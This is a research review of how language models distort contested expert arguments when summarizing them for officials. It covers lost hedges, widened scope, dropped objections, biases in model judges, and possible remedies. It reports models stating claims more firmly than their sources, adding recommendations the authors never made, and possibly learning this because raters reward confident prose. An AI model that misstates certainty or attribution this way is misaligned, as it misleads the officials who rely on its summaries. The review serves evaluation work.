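# How accurately language models summarize contested expert arguments for policy audiences

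## What an accurate summary of a disputed argument preserves

Language models are programs that produce text in response to an instruction. Officials, legislators and their staff increasingly use them to shorten expert work that they lack the time to read in full. Here, "summary" includes a paragraph, a briefing note or a podcast in which synthetic voices talk through a report, and "source" means the document or debate being summarized.

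The accuracy of a summary is harder to judge when the source is a contested argument, meaning one whose premises or conclusion informed experts dispute, than when it is a budget table. An official reading about a dispute needs to learn what each side claims, how firmly, about which cases, and how the other side answers. A summary can get any of these wrong even if every sentence has some basis in the source. Most published tests used models older than those in use in December 2026, so any error rate should be reported with the model's name and date.

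### Faithfulness, truth and calibration

A summary is faithful if its source supports every statement in it, even if some of those statements are false. If a report gives the wrong cost for a government programme, a summary that repeats the figure is still faithful. If the model silently corrects the figure from its background knowledge, the summary is no longer faithful, and it misleads an official who wants to know what the report's writers believe.

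*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) was an early paper to distinguish whether a summary is true from whether its source supports it. In one example, a model summarizing a BBC article about a London mayoral election added the year "2016", which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. Human annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported material in more than 70% of the summaries. Over 90% of the material that came from outside the articles was wrong. The distinction is still useful, but the error rates come from systems several generations old and no longer describe any in use.

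The choice of what counts as evidence can also determine whether human or model summaries score higher. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with the output of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when claims were checked only against the source. Their scores recovered when the same claims were checked against outside knowledge, because human writers had more often deliberately added true context. The stricter, source-only check is usually the right one for contested policy arguments, because context that a model adds, even when true, has no author whom the official can question.

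Calibration, a third idea, describes a whole record of claims. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the certainty a text expresses from both its truth and its writer's calibration. An expert who writes "may" where the evidence justified "will" is too cautious, but a faithful summary still keeps the "may". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, holds its own analysts to a related rule. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), accuracy includes conveying to the reader the message the analyst intended.

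### The layers a summary can damage

The following passage is invented. It is short enough to check by eye and has the parts that real disputes have.

> The proposal would require developers to get government approval before releasing advanced AI models. A security researcher supports it, arguing that such models may help attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders patch them. A model tester also supports it, arguing that developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. A network defender opposes it, answering that approval could delay tools that defenders need. A former regulator, also opposed, answers that regulators may lack the staff to judge a model.

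The plain facts are the easiest part to check: the approval comes from government before release, and the experts are split two against two.

Belem and colleagues list words and phrases that show how certain a writer is, including hedges such as "may", verbs such as "suggest" that do not commit the writer to the claim, and phrases such as "according to". The ODNI standards for intelligence reports assign probabilities to some such words. "Likely" and "probable" both mean 55 to 80%, and "unlikely" means 20 to 45%. If the model tester followed that scale, deleting "probably" would turn a claim with up to a 45% chance of being wrong into a flat assertion. The scale does not include "may", so a summarizer has only the word itself to preserve.

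Scope is the range of cases a claim covers. The word "advanced" limits the proposal to certain models, and "some" limits the claim about what the tests miss. Attribution records who makes each claim. Without "a model tester argues", one person's opinion about developers' tests reads as background fact, which is why the ODNI standards require analysts to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments.

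An accurate summary includes replies to objections, because a reply can restore an argument that an objection defeated. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which proposes a language for AI systems that do science, gives the example of a reviewer who objects that two methods were tested under different conditions. The objection defeats the claim that one method is better. The author then produces records showing that the reviewer consulted an outdated protocol, which restores the original argument. A summary that stopped at the objection would wrongly report that the argument had been defeated. A summary of the approval dispute would make the same error if the model tester had answered the staffing objection by pointing to outside laboratories that could do the work, and the summary left that answer out.

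Balance is the relative weight a text gives to arguments for and against. A summary can include every objection and still be unbalanced, for instance if it gives supporters two paragraphs and opponents half a sentence. Framing is the choice of emphasis, tone and context that makes the same facts seem to favor one side or the other. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that models changed the framing in 21.86% of cases on average. It measured framing changes by the shift in sentiment between source and summary. This measure is rough because it can detect a move from neutral to alarmed wording but may miss a change in the order of the arguments.

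Each summary below is faulty in one main respect.

| Layer damaged | Faulty summary of the invented passage |
|---|---|
| Expressed certainty (a lost hedge) | Under the proposal, developers would need government approval before releasing advanced AI models. One supporter argues that such models help attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders patch them, the other that developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. One opponent answers that approval could delay tools defenders need, the other that regulators may lack the staff to judge a model. |
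| Scope (widened) | Under the proposal, developers would need government approval before releasing AI models. One supporter argues that AI models may help attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders patch them, the other that developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. One opponent answers that approval could delay tools defenders need, the other that regulators may lack the staff to judge a model. |
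| Objections (dropped) | Under the proposal, developers would need government approval before releasing advanced AI models. One supporter argues that such models may help attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders patch them, the other that developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. |
| Framing (changed, facts intact) | Approval could delay tools defenders need, one expert warns, and regulators may lack the staff to judge a model, warns another. Both oppose a proposal to require government approval before developers release advanced AI models. One supporter argues that such models may help attackers find software weaknesses faster than defenders patch them, the other that developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. |

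The lost-hedge summary drops one "may" and so presents a possibility as a present fact. The widened summary drops the word "advanced", which extends both the proposal and the threat to every AI model on the market. The summary without objections would pass a line-by-line check because the source supports each remaining sentence, but leaving out one side tilts the balance. The reframed summary keeps all the claims and hedges and the two-two split, but it opens with the costs of approval and uses "warn" for opponents and "argue" for supporters.

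### Why omission is harder to score than false statement

Every summary must leave things out, so omitting a fact is not in itself an error. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission, unlike a false sentence, leaves nothing in the summary to check against the source. The missing piece may be the qualification or condition on which the source's meaning depends. Before anyone can score coverage, meaning how much of the source's important content a summary includes, someone has to decide what was important.

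Experts do not agree on what a summary should preserve. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), 18 specialists rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, their ratings correlated at 0.60 for meeting transcripts but only 0.16 for the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, where scientists interpret their results. A contested policy argument is more like a discussion section than a meeting transcript. The study's 13 models, with GPT-4o among the newest, chose content very consistently from one run to the next, but their choices correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.24 on average.

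Medicine has gone furthest in addressing omissions, because a summary that leaves out an allergy can lead to a patient being injured. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) note that evaluations of model-written clinical summaries now find that omission is the most common failure. Their detector learned what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. A similar detector for policy briefs would need an archive of human-written briefs that readers on both sides trusted, but human-written briefs tend to reflect their writers' politics.

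The usual automatic check is a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and tested whether judges gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed in 50% of pairs. Eight judge designs succeeded in 79 to 94% when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50 to 63% when it was an omission. Rewording the question did not help meaningfully. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, though the more sensitive of the two methods that used this approach still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. For the approval passage, this approach means asking "does the summary mention that regulators may lack staff?" instead of "is anything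 missing?"

The facts on such a list also need weights, because some matter more than others. Two advanced models that graded the importance of the same clinical details agreed barely more than chance would produce (0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between two model graders rose to 0.66 with a written guide to severity, although Fox and colleagues caution that the graders and the items also differed between the two runs.

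### How researchers score summaries

ROUGE, the oldest automatic score still in wide use, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference text, usually a human-written summary. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so it treats "delay" and "postpone" as close. Neither suits a contested argument well. The summary that drops the hedge differs from a correct one by a single word and would score almost perfectly on ROUGE, while an accurate paraphrase in different words would score worse.

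Entailment scoring tests whether the source implies each summary sentence. It can in principle detect a lost hedge, because "may help attackers" does not imply "help attackers", and Maynez and colleagues found that it tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE or BERTScore did. It cannot detect the dropped objections, since the source implies everything that remains. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) found that all three scores barely distinguished between summaries whose argument structure differed substantially. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that more specialized scores work best on summaries that surface features such as word overlap can already classify, and work poorly on harder ones.

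Newer tests score different aspects of summary quality separately. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, scored faithfulness sentence by sentence and measured completeness, their word for coverage, as the share of a source's key facts that a reader could infer from the summary. On English documents, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 86% and 89% for faithfulness but 50% and 53% for completeness. The categories of key fact varied by type of document, and included counter-arguments for news and interviews but not for government reports. A summary of a government report could therefore omit an objection without lowering its score, unless the objection fit another category.

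Human raters remain the usual standard, and researchers commonly report how far they agree as Krippendorff's alpha. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the formula:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means that raters systematically disagree. Because alpha corrects for chance, it can be low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two raters each mark 90 of 100 sentences as faithful and disagree on 10. If they marked sentences at random at the same rates, they would disagree on 18 on average, so alpha is 1 − 10/18, or 0.44, despite 90% raw agreement. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 or higher is satisfactory, one from 0.67 to 0.80 allows tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

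Raters agree less when the question is subtler. In Min and colleagues' study, agreement was 0.79 when raters matched key facts to summaries, but 0.58 when they judged whether sentences were faithful. Min and colleagues call both figures very high, though 0.58 is poor by the usual thresholds. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts expressed more certainty, alpha was about 0.25. A single rater's opinion on a hedge is therefore weak evidence, and studies of certainty have to average over many people.

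Raters also forgive isolated errors. By the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found in *Averaging Bias* that people tend to call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are. In one of four test collections, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained a sentence that all five model judges flagged as unsupported; in the others, the share was 2 to 14%. An annotator reread a sample of the flagged sentences and confirmed at least half as errors in every collection. The errors included overstatement and misattribution. Such raters would accept a text like the lost-hedge summary, which has one bad claim among five.

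A single overall rating can also let fluent prose hide thin content. Liu and colleagues had raters score each quality separately. The raters scored human summaries higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but scored summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher on coherence.

Model judges are cheap enough to score thousands of summaries, and on some questions they compare well with individual people. The judge that Belem and colleagues used, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated with the human consensus on certainty at 0.47, against 0.34 for the average single annotator. Model judges are less reliable when they compare whole summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, choose between summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. The longer summary won 74% of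 the decided pairs, but 57% when all summaries were held to the same fraction of the article's length. Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed the verdict in 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and prompt layout. Letting the judge declare a tie and making it compare the summaries criterion by criterion reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65%. A padded, one-sided account of the approval dispute could therefore beat a short, balanced one unless the evaluator controls for length, runs both orders and asks about the objections by name.

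## Tests of hedging and scope

A language model can broaden a claim or drop its hedge by changing a single word. Two large studies have counted how often this happens, one measuring scope in summaries of scientific papers and the other measuring certainty in rewritten research findings and X-ray reports. Neither study used a policy dispute, so their error rates apply to policy briefings only by inference, but they show the direction the errors tend to take and how well the usual remedies work.

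### Broader conclusions in science summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length medical articles, which accounted for 600 of the summaries. They tested four older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2) and, in March 2025, six newer ones, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

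Two coders checked each text for three kinds of broad conclusion. A generic makes a claim about a whole category without saying how many of its members the claim covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense result states a finding from one sample in the present tense, as if it held generally. An action-guiding conclusion recommends an action. A text with any of the three counted as generalized. To check the coding, Peters and Chin-Yee had a third researcher code 100 texts without knowing which were model summaries. Agreement was high, at 0.79 to 0.95 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

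Two of their examples resemble policy work. One abstract reported that disinformation had harmed participants' beliefs about climate change. ChatGPT-4 turned this into a claim about people in general, writing that exposure "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change". Another abstract mentioned "immediate implications for government communicators", and Claude 2 turned this into advice that they "should consider using more formal communication designs". A reader would wrongly attribute that recommendation to the researchers. Such added advice appeared in only 1.5 to 3% of the older models' summaries under a plain request. The most common change was from a quantified claim to a generic one.

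Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's summaries of those abstracts contained one under three requests. A dash means the model did not receive that request.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
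| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the study's main result, that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the request. These three models rarely made the opposite error, narrowing a broad conclusion in at most 3 of the 100 summaries. Claude models stayed closest to their sources. Their differences from the abstracts were not statistically significant, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts contained. Newer models generally did worse than older ones from the same developer, with ChatGPT-4.5 as the exception.

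The request for accuracy was an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. Results got worse in five of the six models that received it and improved only in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all models, the instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

*NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest in which medical experts summarize new research for clinicians, also provided a human benchmark for the full-length articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so this does not mean that nearly five times as many summaries contained broad conclusions. If half of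 the experts' summaries had contained one, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did. The odds ratio varied widely, from about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo to about 29 for DeepSeek.

### Whether the yardsticks are fair

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that both benchmarks are unusually cautious. An abstract is among the most cautious parts of a paper, and the discussion section often makes broader claims than the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee marked as errors. Digests for clinicians are also cautious. People read summaries to make sense of a finding, so some broadening may be part of a summary's purpose, and the coding cannot separate exaggeration from ordinary inference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this objection. They assessed only whether the source had made a broad claim, not whether the evidence justified it.

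Their own counts strengthen the objection. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 contained a broad conclusion. Only 20 of those were medical, so 88 of the 100 general science abstracts already had one. Under the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo raised the medical count from 20 to 50 but the general science count only from 88 to 91, and GPT-3.5 Turbo left the general science count at 88. The headline rates therefore come from the medical abstracts, the only group with plenty of room to broaden, and medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" counts as much as turning a trial result into advice, so a rate of 73% doesn't measure how often summaries contain harmful errors.

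Yet readers do treat the forms differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people conclusions from psychology and medicine phrased as generics, in the past tense or with a hedge. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Across all groups, past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions scored 0.30 points lower.

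Training in the field also mattered. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but each of those groups had only about 20 people. A lawyer on a legislative committee may therefore interpret a generic about a security experiment more broadly than the researcher who ran it would.

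The broadening also does not seem to come from unusually free paraphrase. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, compared very short summaries by five models with researchers' summaries of the same biomedical papers. About 46% of the words in the researchers' summaries did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33 to 40% in the models' summaries. Lyu and Ke did not measure scope, but a summary can stay close to the source's vocabulary and still widen a claim by changing a tense or dropping a number.

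For contested arguments, the source's own wording remains the better standard, because experts often disagree about scope itself. Suppose one expert reports that a safeguard failed in tests of three models, and another replies that three models prove little. A summary saying that "the safeguard fails" takes a side in this dispute without mentioning it. Grawitch's objection is a good reason to report added advice, lost numbers and changed tenses separately, so that a shift in style does not count the same as a new recommendation.

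Grawitch also tried the three requests on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not consistently broaden its claims. A test on one article is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 2025 rates hold for later models.

### Measuring certainty distortion

A summary can keep its hedge and still widen a claim. In fact, many of the broad conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found included "may" or "suggests". Belem and colleagues isolated the other half of the problem by asking whether a rewritten text expresses the same claim with the same certainty. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change for one pair of texts is

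δ = c(rewritten text) − c(source)

and certainty distortion is the share of pairs in which the certainty changed at all:

certainty distortion = pairs with δ ≠ 0 ÷ all pairs

δ is positive when the model made a claim firmer and negative when it made the claim weaker. If the rewritten version of a source with ten claims makes three firmer and one weaker, distortion is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, and the ratio of firmer to weaker is 3. If it made two firmer and two weaker, distortion would still be 40% but the ratio would be 1, so a tool can be unbiased on average and still misstate many individual claims.

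Because c can't be read directly off a text, and scoring each text separately missed small differences, Belem and colleagues had a model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts. The texts were labeled only Text A and Text B. The judge reasoned about the signs of certainty in each and chose a point on a five-step scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B", then repeated the comparison with the order reversed. If the two verdicts favored the same text but differed in strength, the researchers kept the milder one. If they favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

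This judge agreed with the human consensus more closely than a typical single annotator did. The consensus came from 129 people who compared 240 pairs of texts, also without knowing which text came from a model. A separate test used research findings that models had rewritten to be weaker, stronger or equally certain. A simpler version of the judge, with three possible answers, correctly labeled 99 of 100 weakened findings and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. Of 100 pairs meant to match in certainty, it labeled the new version stronger in 9 and weaker in 4.

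Some of those 13 pairs may really have differed, because models did the rewriting. Even so, the result suggests that a distortion rate of around 10% could come as much from the judge's errors as from the rewriting, and that when the judge wrongly reports a change, it may tend to report "firmer". Such errors could explain the lowest medical rates, but most of the rates for scientific findings are far too high for that.

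### How often models change certainty

The sources were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". Five models paraphrased each source. They also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in plain language for patients.

Belem and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone distorted certainty in 37.5% of scientific findings for GPT-5.4-nano and up to 64% for Llama 3.3. In the newspaper style, rates ranged from 44% to 75%, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the highest. Manual inspection showed that this model and Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted phrases typical of science journalism and firmer verbs such as "discovered". Rates were lower on the X-ray sentences, at 12.5% to 38%. The paraphrasing figures are more relevant to policy work, because few offices want briefings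 written like news stories.

Journalists also change the certainty of findings. The same judge compared the findings with real news coverage of them and found distortion in 24% of cases. The comparison with the models is loose because the journalists may have known more than the single sentence the models received.

Most of the five models strengthened claims about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. On scientific findings, however, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 erred about equally in both directions. On X-ray sentences, Llama 3.3 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, while GPT-5.4-nano strengthened them three times as often as it weakened them. Some of the overall tendency to strengthen claims would be expected if the sources were tentative, because tentative claims have more room to be strengthened. To check this, the researchers compared equal numbers of tentative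 and confident findings. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50 to 75% of the tentative findings, and the models weakened 20 to 50% of the confident ones.

Larger models from the same three developers still distorted texts. Each cell in the table gives the total share of distorted texts, followed by the shares that became firmer and weaker.

| Model | Findings rewritten as news | X-ray sentences paraphrased |
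|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44.3% (23.2 firmer, 21.1 weaker) | 25.8% (20.8 firmer, 5.0 weaker) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 39.5% (15.1 firmer, 24.4 weaker) | 11.1% (9.8 firmer, 1.3 weaker) |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% (15.1 firmer, 31.0 weaker) | 19.0% (16.2 firmer, 2.8 weaker) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% (49.6 firmer, 25.2 weaker) | 29.1% (19.9 firmer, 9.2 weaker) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% (40.1 firmer, 26.7 weaker) | 27.0% (11.4 firmer, 15.6 weaker) |
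| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% (31.7 firmer, 24.0 weaker) | 27.4% (17.4 firmer, 10.0 weaker) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% (48.6 firmer, 26.7 weaker) | 24.3% (14.8 firmer, 9.5 weaker) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% (49.9 firmer, 19.6 weaker) | 18.6% (15.5 firmer, 3.1 weaker) |

On news rewriting, distortion fell by 19 points from the smallest Claude model to the largest. The GPT models did not improve overall, but the direction of their errors changed. GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them, so an official who discounts every model summary for overconfidence would be correcting in the wrong direction for GPT-5.4's summaries of scientific claims. The judge is also a GPT-5.4 model, so its scores might be biased toward GPT models, although a different kind of estimator ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

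The most advanced models in the table, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are older than the leading models of December 2026. The trend across the three families is uneven, so it gives little basis for guessing how the newer models would score.

### Repeated rewriting and whole documents

Policy documents are often shortened several times, for example from a technical report to a summary, then a briefing note, then talking points. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and compared each version with the original. Nearly all of the damage to scientific findings came in the first round, but the damage to X-ray sentences built up over successive rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray sentences firmer after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became weaker barely changed for any model.

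One possible reason is that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per 100 words as the scientific findings, so each round had more to remove. If that is right, heavily hedged writing such as an intelligence assessment would be at more risk from repeated rewriting than a plain research finding. Nobody has run the same chain with human editors, so it is unclear whether they would do better.

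Officials ask for summaries of whole documents, not single sentences, so the researchers also gave the five smaller models 500 academic abstracts and 800 full findings sections from X-ray reports. The judge first had to find the passage in the output that matched each claim in the source. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the matched claims from the abstracts, and made claims firmer 3 to 11 times as often as they made them weaker. They changed the certainty of only 2 to 5% of the matched claims from the X-ray reports.

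These figures are less well supported than the sentence-level ones. The researchers checked the matching method on 160 constructed pairs of medical texts but not against human annotators, and they present the results as initial evidence. The rates also cover only the claims that the model kept in its summaries, so they exclude any tentative claims it left out.

Even when the error rate per claim is lower, a whole summary can still be likely to contain an error. If a summary has five claims and each independently has a 20% chance of being stated with a different degree of certainty than in the source, the chance that at least one has changed is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

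### Hedges in clinical notes

Clinical notes offer a further test because doctors use hedges to signal what to do next. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" calls for treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 marked statements, each pairing a medical condition with a phrase that places it on one of five levels, such as definitely absent, possible or probable. Three models, GPT-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote handover summaries for other clinicians and plain-language versions for patients.

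In the handover summaries, the models mentioned only 50 to 55% of the conditions. When they did mention one, they kept its original level of certainty 43 to 46% of the time and stated it as plain fact 38 to 42% of the time. In the versions for patients, they kept the original level only 34 to 39% of the time. They almost never added hedging. BERTScore was around 82% throughout and did not reflect the problem.

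Du and colleagues found a much larger shift towards certainty than Belem and colleagues found in X-ray reports. Du and colleagues' method probably explains part of the gap, so the direction of the errors is more trustworthy than their size. They marked uncertainty by matching lists of 9 to 30 phrases for each level, so a hedge that a model put into everyday words could count as lost. Reviewers judged 82% of a sample of the marked statements to be correct. More than a third of the statements are flat denials such as "no pneumonia", so the rates do not describe hedges alone.

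### Settings and instructions as remedies

The two large studies reached opposite results on the simplest technical fix, which is lowering the temperature. This setting controls how randomly a model chooses words, and at 0 the model almost always picks the most likely next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for high-stakes work. Belem and colleagues found that removing randomness raised distortion by 9 to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the added errors made claims firmer.

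Both results could be true, since one concerns the scope of summaries and the other the certainty of single sentences, and the studies tested different models. At a low temperature, a model's most likely wording might keep the source's past tense but drop its "may". Du and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, and under plain instructions the models still lost more than half of the original levels of certainty. They did not compare temperature settings, but their result shows that a low temperature does not prevent this loss. Many chat products also do not let users change the temperature.

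Instructions have also had mixed results. A general request to avoid inaccuracies backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee. Belem and colleagues told models to keep the meaning, then added an instruction to add nothing unsupported, and then one to keep the original certainty. Averaged over five models, the three instructions together cut distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases of scientific findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% in rewritten news. The first two reduced errors, but the models still made claims firmer more often than weaker. The two kinds of error became roughly equally common only when the instruction about certainty was added.

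This is the second case in the worked example, with two claims firmer and two weaker. Balance is an improvement for someone tracking the average tone of a thousand summaries. It helps an official reading a single summary much less, because any given sentence still has about a 40% chance of being firmer or weaker than its source, and the official has no way to tell which.

Du and colleagues also got better results when they told the models to rely only on the source, add no new diagnoses and keep hedged statements hedged. The share of conditions that kept their original level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was only 63%. The three studies suggest that naming what to preserve works better than asking for accuracy in general. For a policy brief, the instruction might be to keep every "may" and "probably" and to say which cases each claim covers, though nobody has tested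 that wording on policy texts.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers make models report results in the past tense. A later survey by Peters and colleagues casts doubt on whether this would help. Laypeople in the survey still read past-tense findings as applying widely, and they differed from psychologists more in how they read the past tense than in how they read generics. Readers would rely less on tense to judge how widely a finding applies if the summary stated who or what the researchers tested.

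The remaining option is to check each finished summary against its source. Belem and colleagues propose using a second model to reject rewrites that change how certain a claim is. Such a checker would need to be stricter than current ones. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a benchmark on turning scientific papers into policy briefs, found that leading models often accepted overstated claims as fully supported.

### Proposed causes

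No study has established why models do this, but some explanations have less support than others. Belem and colleagues tested whether models firm up claims they already treat as true. They asked models for their view of each scientific finding and found no meaningful link between those views and the changes in certainty. Shortening explains only part of the effect, because the effect remained when they compared texts of similar length. Random word choice does not explain it either, because distortion rose when they removed the randomness.

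Another possibility is that models copy the habits of the writing they were trained on. Journalists often remove hedges, and scientists themselves tend to generalize beyond their samples. This fits the high rates for news rewriting, and it might explain why Belem and colleagues found less distortion in X-ray reports, a genre with firm conventions for expressing doubt. They also suggest that training data contains many general scientific claims, which gives models familiar, firmer phrasings to substitute, whereas a report on one patient's lungs is new to them. Arguments about AI policy are mostly general claims, so they would probably be distorted more like the scientific findings than the X-ray reports, but this is an untested guess.

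Peters and Chin-Yee, like Belem and colleagues, also point to the later stage of training, in which developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers, models will learn to give them. Consistent with this, Peters and colleagues found that both models rated generics as more credible and more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked for the best way to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the people who made a choice. However, DeepSeek-V3.1 usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did. These ratings also cannot show why a model words a summary as it does.

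Failure to recognize hedges explains at most part of their loss in summaries. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain individual statements were, it chose the right level 78% of the time. Its own summaries, written under plain instructions, kept the right level only 46% of the time. When asked directly, it did worst on "possible" statements, which it tended to confuse with neighboring levels, so some hedges may be lost because the model misreads them. The gap between recognizing a hedge and keeping it is larger, and is what one would expect if training rewards fluent and decisive prose. Running the same rewriting task on a model before and after the later stage of training would test that explanation.

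## Tests of whether both sides of a dispute survive

A summary can keep every hedge and still mislead an official by leaving out most of what one side argued. To detect this, an evaluator has to compare the arguments in the source with those in the summary. Most of the research uses parliamentary debates and political news, where the opposing sides are easy to identify. None of these studies used a dispute among AI or security experts.

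### Turning a debate into a graph

The most detailed method comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who in April 2026 compared debates in the European Parliament with summaries by two Claude models. Before voting, members debate a resolution made up of numbered paragraphs, or provisions. The method puts each provision and every argument from the debate in a graph. A language model classifies pairs of statements by whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. Each support or attack becomes an arrow pointing to a provision or another argument.

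The next step gives every provision a strength from 0 to 1, where a score above 0.5 means net support and a score below it means net opposition. Provisions start at 0.5. Arguments start at 0.2, which the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results in early trials. A rule called DF-QuAD then adjusts these strengths. Rago, Toni and colleagues developed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to help people with complicated decisions.

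DF-QuAD first combines all the supports into one total and all the attacks into another. Two arguments with strengths a and b combine to

a + b − ab

A third joins in the same way, so each extra argument adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds 1. If v₀ is the starting strength, v₊ the combined support and v₋ the combined attack, then

strength = v₀ + (1 − v₀)(v₊ − v₋) when support is larger

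strength = v₀ − v₀(v₋ − v₊) otherwise

The provision's score moves toward 1 or 0 in proportion to the gap between the two totals. When arguments support or attack each other, the rule adjusts their strengths first.

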